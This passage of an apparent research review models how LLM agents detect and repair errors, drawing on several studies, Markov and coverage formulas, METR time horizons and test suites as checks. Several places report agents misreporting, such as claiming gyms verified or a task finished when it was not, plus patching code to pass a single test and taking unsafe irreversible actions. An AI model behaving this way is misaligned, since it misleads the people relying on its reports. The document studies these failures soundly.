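The right figure depends on why the runs ended. If the agents stopped because they had declared the task finished, the errors reached the user, and 40 per cent is correct. If a step limit or a crash stopped them, they might have repaired some of the errors had they continued, and the adjusted figure is better, as long as the crashes were unrelated to how hard the errors were to repair.

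Outside interruptions are common in some collections of runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined failures in multi-agent systems. In one collection, a model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of 58 runs, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. *Failure as a Process* avoids this problem by excluding incomplete runs, but that may also remove some of the hardest ones. Of its 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or did not finish.

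### Wrong steps come in clusters

Agents are more likely to make an error right after another error, which makes a second fault during recovery likely. Rahman and colleagues found that in software work, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

A two-state Markov chain reproduces the average error rate well. Let p be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and s the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one. In the long run, the share of wrong steps is

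p / (p + 1 − s)

which gives 4.8 per cent for software and 11.2 per cent for terminal work. The annotators' labels give 4.3 and 10.9 per cent.

The chain does much worse at predicting how many runs contain no wrong step. Terminal runs averaged 31 steps, and with a 5.3 per cent chance of a first error at each step, about 18 per cent of runs of that length would be free of errors, but 55 per cent of the terminal runs were. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that some tasks are much harder than others for a given agent. If so, a wrong step is partly a sign that the run is a hard one, in which the next step was more likely to be wrong anyway. The jump from 5.3 to 58.1 per cent therefore probably overstates how much one mistake causes the next. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing steps within repeated runs of the same task by the same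 agent.

Clustering has the benefit of making error-free runs more likely at a given overall error rate. If 10.9 per cent of steps were wrong and the errors were independent, only about 3 per cent of 31-step runs would be error-free. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the same general point about positive dependence between errors. Clustering was weaker in the reasoning traces it examined, where the error rate rose from 3.1 per cent after a correct step to 8.9 per cent after a wrong one.

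The chain's other transition, from a wrong step to a correct one, does not necessarily mean that the agent has repaired its error. After a wrong step in a terminal task, the next step was correct 42 per cent of the time, yet agents solved only 19 per cent of the terminal tasks in which they had made a mistake. The annotators judged each step on its own, so a sensible command run in the wrong folder could count as correct. They labelled the last step correct in about 84 per cent of failed software and terminal runs. A model of an agent's reliability therefore needs a state for files or beliefs that are still wrong, because whether the last step was wrong is a poor indicator of this.

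*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) studied agents making production decisions. It found that accuracy per step never recovered after an error, and it describes errors as absorbing states. This cannot be true of agents in general, given the 725 repairs in *When to Intervene?*, but it may be a fair approximation for tasks in which each decision builds on the previous one and nothing reveals a mistake.

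### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

Deliberate recovery takes an agent through steps like Bavuso's for computers: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause and fixing it. Coverage by this route is

c = P(noticed) × P(diagnosed | noticed) × P(repaired | diagnosed)

where each step must happen before the recovery window closes. If an agent notices 80 per cent of its errors, diagnoses half of those correctly and repairs 90 per cent of the ones it has diagnosed, coverage is 0.36. Perfect detection would raise it only to 0.45, while perfect diagnosis would raise it to 0.72.

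*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs and found that in 68 of them (72 per cent), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified.

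An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs (31 per cent). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response removed the wrong state completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the agent got stuck again.

The absence of any complete repair follows from how the faults were chosen. All 95 runs had failed, and the annotation protocol was to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, so a fully repaired fault would not qualify. The agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 of them, the chosen fault came later than the step that human labellers had earlier called decisive, usually because the agents had repaired the error at that step and then failed for another reason. These runs can show where error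 handling breaks down, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that it succeeds.

Agents also waste many steps when they misdiagnose an error. In 24 per cent of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process*, the agent detected that something was wrong but mostly spent the rest of the run trying to fix the wrong cause. These attempts lasted a median of 21 steps after lock-in and made up 39 per cent of all steps agents took after that point. In another 15 per cent of failed runs, the agent mainly repeated an approach that had already failed.

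*Failure as a Process* also reports that 92 per cent of successful runs responded to at least one sign of an error, compared with 37 per cent of failed runs, although such signs appeared about equally often in both. It concludes that recovery depends more on acting on a sign than on receiving one. The comparison is somewhat biased against the failed runs, because it counts only their responses before lock-in, which often came within a step of the decisive error, whereas successful runs could respond at any point.

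Rahman and colleagues found that agents were about as likely to solve a task after a first mistake whether or not they acknowledged the mistake. The solve rates differed by no more than two percentage points in both software and terminal work. Combining the two kinds of work makes noticing a mistake appear harmful, because agents noticed mistakes mostly in terminal work, where they seldom recovered whether or not they noticed. Noticing may still help, but its benefit could be hidden if agents are more likely to notice the mistakes that cause the most trouble, which are also the hardest to repair.

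In software work, agents failed to acknowledge 76 per cent of their first mistakes but still solved most of the tasks. A failing test can push an agent towards a working solution even if the agent never identifies its mistake. *When to Intervene?* also found no identifiable moment of recognition in 172 of its 725 repairs. An agent that keeps switching between two product pages, for example, may eventually choose the right product without noting that it was going in circles. Multiplying the three probabilities leaves out repairs without recognition, so the result is a lower limit on total coverage.

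Worker agents in a team seem to repair few of each other's errors. *MASIF* (2026) classified intermediate errors in multi-agent systems by how the systems absorbed them. The agent that made the error corrected it within a turn or so in 20.3 per cent of cases and worked around it in 14.3 per cent. A manager or planner redirected the work in 9.8 per cent, and another worker agent repaired the error in 1.4 per cent.

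*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* classifies only 35 of the 95 runs as repairable by restoring a good copy of the agent's state from just before the fault. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

### How precise the labels are

Language models helped produce many of these annotations. For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a draft, and two people then reviewed each failed run and set the final labels. They agreed closely on the timing, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance). But both reviewers started from the same draft, so they may have accepted the same mistakes in it.

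When Rahman and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find the first mistake in failed terminal runs, it chose the correct step in 24.6 per cent of them and came within three steps in 41.9 per cent. A first mistake is not always the decisive error, so these figures don't directly measure the accuracy of the drafts, but they suggest that the reviewers had a lot to correct. Moving either the decisive error or lock-in by one step would change a recovery window by as much as the median window's length, so the median is sensitive to small labelling errors. The finding that a fifth of windows lasted more than ten steps is less sensitive to them.

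Claude made the classifications in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and no human checked the records. In 59 per cent of the 88 runs that people had already labelled, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the one they had marked as decisive. It chose an earlier step than they did in 37 runs, which is expected because it was looking for the earliest deviation. No such comparison exists for whether an agent ignored the evidence or only failed to mention it, so the split between 41 and 19 runs is less certain than the timing.

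Rahman and colleagues could not identify a first mistake in 588 failed runs, or 43 per cent of all failures. They describe these failures as building up gradually through several weak decisions. Detection delay is hard to define for such runs, and a model in which each failure starts with a single fault would leave them out.

### Newer agents and longer tasks

Most of these results describe models from 2025. *Failure as a Process* used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open-weight models. The software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied came largely from the same models. *When to Intervene?* covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. On desktop tasks where all of the paper's three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4 per cent. Across the wider set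 of shared tasks, the median repair time was two steps for both models.

The most recent measurements come from *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested six agents, including ones based on GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. The tasks span several desktop applications, and a value the agent finds in one becomes an input to the next. The researchers know the correct value at every stage, so they can trace a failure to the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded.

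In 619 failed runs, the median error became apparent 17 steps after the action that caused it, and 78.1 per cent of errors took at least three steps. In one run, Kimi-K3 failed to open a customer's order history at step 3 and kept building on the mistake until step 43, when it falsely reported that it had finished. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so when an error became apparent, the screenshot showing its cause was often gone or about to disappear. Errors still hidden when a run ended have no measured delay, so typical delays may be even longer.

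The table compares the main intervals from these studies. Each interval starts or ends at a different event, so the numbers can differ and all be correct.

| Study | Interval | Errors included | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure as a Process* | Decisive error to lock-in | Failed terminal runs | 1 |
| *When to Intervene?* | Error to repair | Repaired errors on desktop tasks | 2 |
| *When to Intervene?* | Error to repair | Repaired errors on websites | 3 |
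| *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | Fault to final wrong output or end of run | Failed multi-agent runs | 5.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Root cause to first clear sign | Failed runs across desktop applications | 17 |

The 17-step figure shows that the one-step recognition delay in *When to Intervene?* cannot be applied to longer, more connected tasks. The one-step delay came only from errors that agents recognised and repaired, many of which were probably visible on the next screen. The 17 steps do not show that newer models' errors stay hidden for longer, because the tasks changed as well as the models.

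Hu and colleagues also replayed the failed runs and let agents take over between 0 and 25 steps after the error, without telling them that anything was wrong. Across all agents and starting points, the highest rate of noticing the error was 44.0 per cent, and the highest rate of completing the task in at least one of three attempts was 25.5 per cent. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9 per cent of a related set of tasks when it started without an earlier error, but it noticed at most 18.5 per cent of the errors in its own failed runs. The number of test cases falls from 602 immediately after the error to 231 after 25 steps, so differences in success between earlier and later starting points may partly reflect differences in the cases tested.

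Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of successful recovery raised the share of errors it detected from 19.9 to 35.2 per cent. Its average score for the parts of each task completed rose from 5.0 to 16.1 per cent, so it still left most of the work undone.

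## Calculating an agent's long-run reliability from detection delay

An agent that works for a hundred steps will probably make several errors, and it completes the task only if it repairs all the ones that matter. To estimate its chance of doing so, count only the productive steps, which advance the task, and leave out those spent on repairs. Let e be the chance that a productive step introduces an error, and c the coverage. Each productive step then does lasting harm with probability e(1 − c), and the chance of completing N of them without lasting harm is

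success = (1 − e(1 − c))^N

This formula makes five assumptions:

- Every productive step has the same chance of an error, whatever happened earlier.
- Every error has the same coverage, whatever happened to the others.
- A repair removes the error completely, and the agent makes no new error while repairing.
- Any unrepaired error makes the task fail, and nothing else does.
- The agent can take as many steps as it needs.

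The detection delay enters through c. Suppose that 95 per cent of errors are detectable, that a repairable error remains repairable from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and that detection always takes d steps. This is the race between detection and the closing recovery window, with a constant delay:

c = 0.95 × 0.9^d

The table uses e = 0.02 and N = 100. All these inputs, and the costs and limits added below, are illustrative.

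| Detection delay in steps | Coverage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.561 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.331 | 0.26 |
| Never detected | 0 | 0.13 |

The agent averages two errors per task in every row, but cutting the detection delay from ten steps to one nearly triples its chance of success.

### Halving the delay or halving the error rate

Halving the ten-step delay raises success from 0.26 to 0.41, while halving the error rate instead raises it to 0.51. To reach 0.51 by shortening the delay alone, the agent would have to detect errors after about 3.4 steps.

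In this model, halving the error rate always reduces losses more than halving the detection delay. Let x be the chance that an error is still repairable after half the delay, so that x² is the chance after the full delay. If every error is detectable, halving the delay reduces the share of lost errors from 1 − x² to 1 − x, which divides the losses by 1 + x. This is less than 2, the factor from halving the error rate. Undetectable errors widen the gap, because faster detection doesn't prevent the losses they cause.

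This result depends on a repairable error having the same chance of becoming unrepairable at every step. If every error instead stayed repairable for exactly eight steps, an agent with a detection delay of ten steps would repair nothing and succeed 13 per cent of the time. Halving its error rate would raise this to 37 per cent, and halving its delay would raise it to 90 per cent. A developer choosing between a more careful agent and a faster detector therefore needs to know how the time that errors stay repairable varies, as well as its average.

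### Checking every k steps

Now suppose the agent notices nothing by itself, and a check at the end of every k steps finds all detectable errors. An error in the last step before a check is found at age 0, and one in the first step at age k − 1. Averaging the chance of repair over these ages gives

c = 0.95 (1 − 0.9^k) / (0.1k)

If checks were free, it would be best to check after every step. The next table includes their cost and a loss of $100 for each failed task.

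| Steps between checks | Coverage | Chance of success | Mean cost, $1 per check | Mean cost, $0.10 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.90 | $110 | $20 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.82 | $68 | $23 |
| 4 | 0.817 | 0.69 | $56 | $33 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 0.47 | $63 | $54 |
| 20 | 0.417 | 0.31 | $74 | $70 |
| No checks | 0 | 0.13 | $87 | $87 |

At $1 per check, the best interval is four steps, and checking after every step costs more than never checking. At $0.10 per check, checking after every step is best. For $1 checks, the square-root rule for inspections gives an interval of about three steps, which is slightly too short, partly because the rule counts the full $100 for every lost error even though a task can fail only once.

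Evenly spaced checks make sense if the window is equally likely to close at any step, but it may close only when the agent takes an action such as deleting a file or sending a message. If one step in ten is such an action, the average chance of staying repairable is still 0.9 per step. A check immediately before each of these actions would find every detectable error while it was still repairable. Coverage would then be 0.95 with about ten checks per task, compared with 0.619 for ten evenly spaced checks.

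These actions are hard to recognise beforehand. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in agents' runs, such as destroying data unnecessarily, and three-quarters of them were irreversible. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions, which were found only when a language model read the whole run. A rule that requires a check before any command on a fixed list would therefore probably miss many unsafe actions.

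### Rework and a limit on steps

A repair costs steps as well. Suppose the agent discards everything it has done since the error and then needs five more steps to put things right. Each repaired error costs g = d + 5 steps, or ten steps when the delay is five. If the agent may take at most M steps in total, it succeeds only if it repairs every error and makes few enough of them to stay within the limit:

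success = Σ C(N, x) (ec)^x (1 − e)^(N − x)

where x is the number of repaired errors, C(N, x) is the number of ways to place them among the N productive steps, and the sum runs from x = 0 to the largest whole number not above (M − N)/g. With N = 100 and e = 0.02, the chances of success are as follows.

| Limit on total steps | Delay 1 | Delay 5 | Delay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
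| 110 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 120 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 130 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

A tight step limit removes much of the benefit of fast detection. Reducing the delay from five steps to one raises success by 34 percentage points without a limit but by only eight with a limit of 110, because the agent finds errors that it has no steps left to repair. A limit that leaves 30 spare steps makes almost no difference at any of these delays. A developer who tests a better detector under a tight limit could wrongly conclude that it hardly helps.

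Checks can use up the spare steps too. If each check takes one step, checking every five steps uses all 20 spare steps under a limit of 120. The agent then has no steps left for repairs and succeeds only in the 13 per cent of runs with no errors. Checking every ten steps leaves enough for one ten-step repair and raises the success rate to about 30 per cent.

These figures assume that the agent makes no errors during rework. Suppose instead that every rework step has the same chance of an error as a productive step. Let s be the chance that one step, along with any rework it leads to, ends well. Then

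s = 1 − e + ec s^g

With a delay of five and no limit, s is about 0.990, and the chance of completing a hundred productive steps drops from 0.41 to 0.37.

A developer could also limit how long the agent works on one repair. In *Failure as a Process*, successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones a median of 12. The paper recommends capping the effort because repairs that run longer than the typical successful one rarely help. But a cap of five steps would cut off about half of the recoveries that would otherwise succeed. If an agent starts equal numbers of repairs that will succeed and repairs that will fail, and their lengths follow exponential distributions with these medians, about 27 per cent of the repairs still unfinished after 12 steps would eventually succeed. Whether to continue then also depends on how much time and computing more steps would take compared with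 starting again, which the two medians don't show.

A limit on total steps saves money on runs that can no longer succeed. According to *Failure as a Process*, only 18 per cent of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 28 per cent, the agent spent most of the remaining steps on checks that could not change the outcome.

### Which inputs the data can supply

The error rate is the easiest input to estimate. After a correct step, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied made an error 3.0 per cent of the time in software tasks and 5.3 per cent of the time in terminal tasks. An e of 0.02 is therefore somewhat optimistic for those agents, though newer ones may do better.

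The detectable share of 0.95 has much weaker support. *Failure as a Process* found a visible sign of an error in 72 per cent of failed runs and 74 per cent of successful ones. If only 72 per cent of errors were detectable, success with a delay of five would drop from 0.41 to 0.31. That share is closer to what an agent can expect if it waits for something to go visibly wrong. A deliberate check might reveal errors that give no visible sign, so the detectable share could be higher.

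An outside monitor did not close this gap. *Failure as a Process* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs without knowing how they ended. It flagged between 3.7 and 8.7 per cent of failures before lock-in. Even if every warning had led to a repair, the monitor would have prevented at most 8.7 per cent of the agents' unrecovered errors. In the example with a delay of five, this would raise success from 0.41 to about 0.45.

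The recovery window has been timed mainly in failed runs, where 60.9 per cent of decisive errors left at least one step for recovery. Using this share instead of 0.9 for a one-step delay would reduce coverage from 0.855 to 0.58, and success from 0.75 to 0.43. These figures are too pessimistic for errors in general, and the replays by Bu and colleagues suggest a slower decline. Qwen3-VL-Plus's completion rate was multiplied by about 0.9 with each further step between one and three steps after the error, and by about 0.95 between three and five. But it finished only 46 per cent of the tasks even when it took over after one step, so a model based on these replays would have to start well below 0.95.

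The measured delays range from one step to 17, and no study discussed here reports both the delay and the recovery window for the same set of errors, including repaired and unrepaired ones. A calculation that combines a delay from one study with a window from another does not describe any observed agent. It is safer to measure coverage directly and use the formula to estimate how a change in the delay would affect coverage.

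The formula also leaves out failures without a distinct error. Rahman and colleagues found no identifiable first mistake in 1,396 runs, but 588 of these (42 per cent) still failed. The formula would count all 1,396 as successes. If the same share of the runs counted as successes failed in the example with a delay of five, the probability of success would drop from 0.41 to 0.24. Better error detection might not help with these gradual failures.

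### Testing a chain without memory

The formula describes a very simple Markov chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) fits larger ones. Its program, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, then counts how often each state leads to every other state, to success or to failure. Before accepting a chain, the program runs two tests. The first compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. The second checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, after a penalty for the extra parameters.

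For each of seven agent designs, Tran-Truong and Le generated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and tested it on the rest. The chains fitted well, and the predicted chance of success by a given step was never more than 0.053 from the share of runs that had succeeded by then. However, a Markov chain had generated the runs, so the experiment shows that the program can recover a chain where there is one. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge that it does not show that real agents' runs are Markov. They have not yet applied the method to real runs from SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, because they lack suitable data on the individual steps.

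In another experiment, they generated 15 collections of runs in which the next state depended on the previous two. The test on the number of steps to success rejected none of the fitted memoryless chains, while the test for longer memory rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict when agents finish but get the sequence of states wrong, so an analyst who used it to estimate the effect of a better detector could get the wrong answer.

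The test for longer memory compares only one step of memory with two. If the chain's states are "edit a file" and "run a command", the test is unlikely to reveal that an agent has been in the wrong folder for twenty steps.

If the chance of recovery depends on an error's age, the model needs more detailed states. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tran-Truong and Le give an error the same chance of recovery at every step and leave semi-Markov models to future work. But an analyst can include age in an ordinary Markov chain by replacing the state "working with a latent error" with separate states for an error one step old, two steps old, and so on. Each state can have its own probabilities of detection and lock-in. The analyst then has more probabilities to estimate, with few observations for the oldest errors.

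### When errors come in clusters

If errors come in clusters and one repair deals with a whole cluster, e should be the rate of clusters, with the detection delay measured from the first error in each. In the terminal runs of Rahman and colleagues, 10.9 per cent of steps were wrong, but only about 4.7 per cent began a new cluster, meaning that they were wrong and followed a correct step. A cluster contained 2.4 wrong steps on average. Using the cluster rate for e, with a coverage of 0.561, gives a 52 per cent chance of success over 31 steps. Treating every wrong step as a separate error that needs its own repair gives 22 per cent.

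Clustering also makes repairs less likely to succeed. Suppose a repair takes five steps and any new error during those steps makes it fail. At the normal error rate of 2 per cent, coverage in the example with a delay of five falls from 0.561 to 0.507, and success over a hundred steps falls from 0.41 to 0.37. If the error rate rises to 30 per cent during a repair, coverage falls to 0.094 and success to 0.16. Assuming that any new error ruins the repair is pessimistic, because an agent can often correct a second mistake without abandoning the repair. Still, an analyst who measures e over whole runs and applies that average to repairs could greatly overestimate coverage.

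### Half-lives and time horizons

If the chance of lasting harm is the same at every step, the probability of success falls exponentially with task length. The half-life is the task length at which that probability is 50 per cent. In the examples, it is about 240 steps with a detection delay of one, 79 with a delay of five and 51 with a delay of ten.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a similar quantity in human working time. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this horizon is literally a half-life, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. The 80 per cent horizon would then be

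ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322

times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's values were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

Success falls exponentially for any fixed coverage c, because c affects only the half-life. The formula therefore does not support Ord's use of the constant failure rate as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. For the same reason, the ratio of 0.322 can test whether the failure rate is constant, but it gives no information about the detection delay.

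The ratio is also a less direct measurement than it seems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. With t for human time, h for the 50 per cent horizon and β for the slope, the curve is

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Setting this to 0.8 gives a ratio of 4^(−1/β). The 80 per cent horizon therefore depends on the fitted slope, and results on much longer tasks also influence that slope.

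A constant failure rate gives an exponential curve, which on METR's scale is everywhere at least as steep as a logistic curve with β = 1. If one constant rate applied to all tasks, the fitted ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon would be at least 0.25, apart from sampling error. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, report 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6. If this is the change in log-odds per doubling of task length, it corresponds to β = 0.87 and a ratio of 0.20. A single constant rate therefore fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not METR's agents in general.

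Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted a reanalysis that used the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. The shape parameter was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. The table below applies three curves to an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours.

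| Curve | Ratio of 80 to 50 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 8.7 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.87 | 0.20 | 3.0 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 0.15 | 31 seconds |

Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves disagree even more at 99 per cent, by a factor of 20, and concludes that horizons at that level are deeply uncertain. Kwa and colleagues say their dataset is too small to measure even a 95 per cent horizon with confidence. An operator who needs 99 per cent reliability would have to test the agent on many short tasks, because a curve fitted around 50 per cent cannot determine the 99 per cent horizon.

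### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The failure rate can fall across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each one. Suppose the chance of lasting harm is 0.002 per step in half the tasks and 0.02 in the other half. Average success is 0.476 over 100 steps and 0.344 over 200. If every task had the same constant rate, doubling the length would square the chance of success, giving 0.226. The failure rate seems to drop by more than half after the first hundred steps because a larger share of the successes comes from the easy half as tasks get longer. In this mixture, the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is 0.24, within METR's range.

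Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant rates can produce any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less. A rate that rises within each task can also produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough. So the curve alone cannot show that agents become more reliable as they proceed.

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these explanations. In the mixture above, two independent runs of a 100-step task both succeed with probability 0.344, the average of the two squared success probabilities. One run of a 200-step task succeeds with the same probability. This equality holds for any mixture of constant failure rates, because two runs of 100 steps carry the same risk as one run of 200. If the failure rate rises within tasks, two short runs are safer than one long one, and if it falls, they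 are less safe. The comparison assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length.

There is good evidence that difficulty varies. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, which found that an agent's runs on the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60 per cent. Another analysis cited by Zhao found the task length at which an agent has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in all of four runs. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon for one run. With constant rates within tasks, it would be four times shorter.

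Zhao tested the direction of change in two releases of METR's data. In the main analyses, no 95 per cent interval lay entirely on the side of a falling rate. Because runs started together can share problems, Zhao also compared runs from different batches. In that comparison, the intervals for all five leading models in the older release, and for three of five in the newer one, indicated that the rate rises at some point. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, none of ten intervals indicated this. The result therefore depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times.

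If the detection delay grew during a run, the rate would rise. An increase from one step to ten would raise the formula's chance of lasting harm per productive step from 0.003 to 0.013. Zhao points out that METR's results could look the same if task difficulty grew faster than the time people need for the tasks. METR's data cannot separate these explanations because no task appears at more than one length. Zhao suggests giving agents several lengths of the same task, each containing the shorter ones, and running each length repeatedly. Researchers could then inject errors at known steps to find out whether agents recover less often late in a run or whether the later work is harder.

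## Tests and execution feedback as error detectors for coding agents

Coding agents have an advantage over most other agents because they can run what they write and get feedback from the results. Rahman and colleagues credit this feedback for the higher recovery rate they found in software work. Its value depends on which errors it reveals and how soon.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the working days between two dates. The table lists the ways to detect a mistake, roughly in order of delay. A unit test runs a small part of the program and compares the result with the expected one.

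| Detector | When it reports | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and type checks | Before the program runs | A missing bracket, or text where the function needs a date |
| Run-time errors | When the faulty line runs | A crash when the two dates are the same |
| Existing unit tests | At the next test run | A change that breaks the payroll, which used to work |
| Tests the agent writes | Once it has written and run them | A count that is one day short |
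| Code review | Hours or days later | A second holiday calendar in a project that already has one |
| Use | Days to years later | A missing public holiday in a country nobody considered |

The first two detectors use no information about what the program is for, so they can't tell a wrong count from a right one. The others depend on somebody's idea of the right answer. Using the program can reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated, but by then a year of payslips may have been calculated from the wrong count.

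### The strength of a test suite

Let the strength s of a test suite be the share of wrong programs that it rejects. Nobody can list every wrong program, but mutation testing can estimate s. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The estimate of s is the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test.

For example, a function returns "true" if a person's age is at least 18, and its only test checks that it returns "true" for age 30. The tool produces three mutants: one returns "true" only for ages above 18, one only for ages up to 18, and one for every age. The test rejects only the second mutant, so the estimate of s is one third. Adding tests for ages 17 and 18 raises the estimate to 1.

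Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, is a different measure and is unrelated to the coverage factor c. The single test already gives the one-line function 100 per cent code coverage. Code coverage would still be 100 per cent if the test called the function and ignored the result, but that test would reject none of the three mutants.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that high code coverage need not mean effective fault detection. It also cites evidence that tests which detect more mutants (copies of a program with small deliberate changes) tend to detect more real faults, although the usual changes do not represent every kind of fault. For example, swapping one symbol for another does not closely resemble a fault caused by misunderstanding what the user wanted.

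Like any coverage factor, s depends on which errors occur. Popov and Strigini point out that correcting a program can increase its undetected failures if the correction removes a fault that the checker would have caught and introduces one that the checker misses.

### Retrying until the tests pass

A developer can let an agent try again until its program passes the tests. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, and right programs always pass. An attempt passes and is right with probability p, or passes and is wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). Otherwise the tests reject it and the agent starts again with the same probabilities. The program that finally passes is therefore right with probability

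p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

however many attempts the agent may make. With s = 0.8, this is 0.83 for p = 0.5 and 0.36 for p = 0.1.

Extra attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. The table shows the possible outcomes, in per cent, for p = 0.1 and s = 0.8.

| Attempts allowed | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
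|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 72 |
| 3 | 22 | 40 | 37 |
| 10 | 34 | 62 | 4 |
| No limit | 36 | 64 | 0 |

With ten attempts, a developer who counted only passes would see a success rate of 96 per cent, but most of the failures that the tests detected would have been replaced by incorrect programs in use.

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is right by 1/(1 − s), which is 5 here. Hard tasks need much stronger tests than easy ones. For nine in ten accepted programs to be right, s must be at least 0.89 when p is 0.5, and at least 0.988 when p is 0.1.

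Retrying also reduces the accuracy of accepted programs when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the rest, with s = 0.8. If the agent makes one attempt at each task, 83 per cent of the accepted programs are correct. With unlimited attempts, the share falls to 67 per cent, because every hard task ends in an accepted program and most of the programs accepted for hard tasks are wrong.

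Real attempts are not independent, since the agent normally reads the error message before it tries again. The message can raise p by pointing to the fault. It can also lower s, because the agent may change the program just enough to pass the failing test, for example by returning the expected value for that one input.

### The acceptance test in recovery blocks

Retrying until a test passes resembles the recovery block, an older method of tolerating software faults. A recovery block has a primary program, a secondary program that does the same job differently, and an acceptance test. If the primary's result fails the test, the system restores its earlier state and runs the secondary. If the secondary's result also fails, the system delivers nothing, which Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie (1990) call a benign failure in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*. They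 call it a catastrophic failure when the system delivers a wrong result.

Their Markov model distinguishes independent faults from related ones, which affect several parts in the same way, perhaps because all the designers used the same faulty specification. Let qP be the chance per run that an independent fault shows up in the primary, qS the chance that one then shows up in the secondary as well, and qT the chance of one in the acceptance test. In the simplified version of the model, the recovery block is more reliable than the primary alone only if

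qT < qP(1 − qS) / (1 − qP qS)

The right-hand side is roughly the probability that the primary fails and the secondary succeeds. With qP = 0.01 and qS = 0.05, the condition allows the acceptance test to fail in at most 0.95 per cent of runs. Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie expect most systems to meet the condition easily, because an acceptance test is usually simpler than the program it checks.

Related faults do not affect the comparison because they cause a failure with or without the recovery block. The failure is benign if both programs share the fault, because the acceptance test rejects both results, but catastrophic if the primary and the acceptance test share it, because the test accepts the wrong result.

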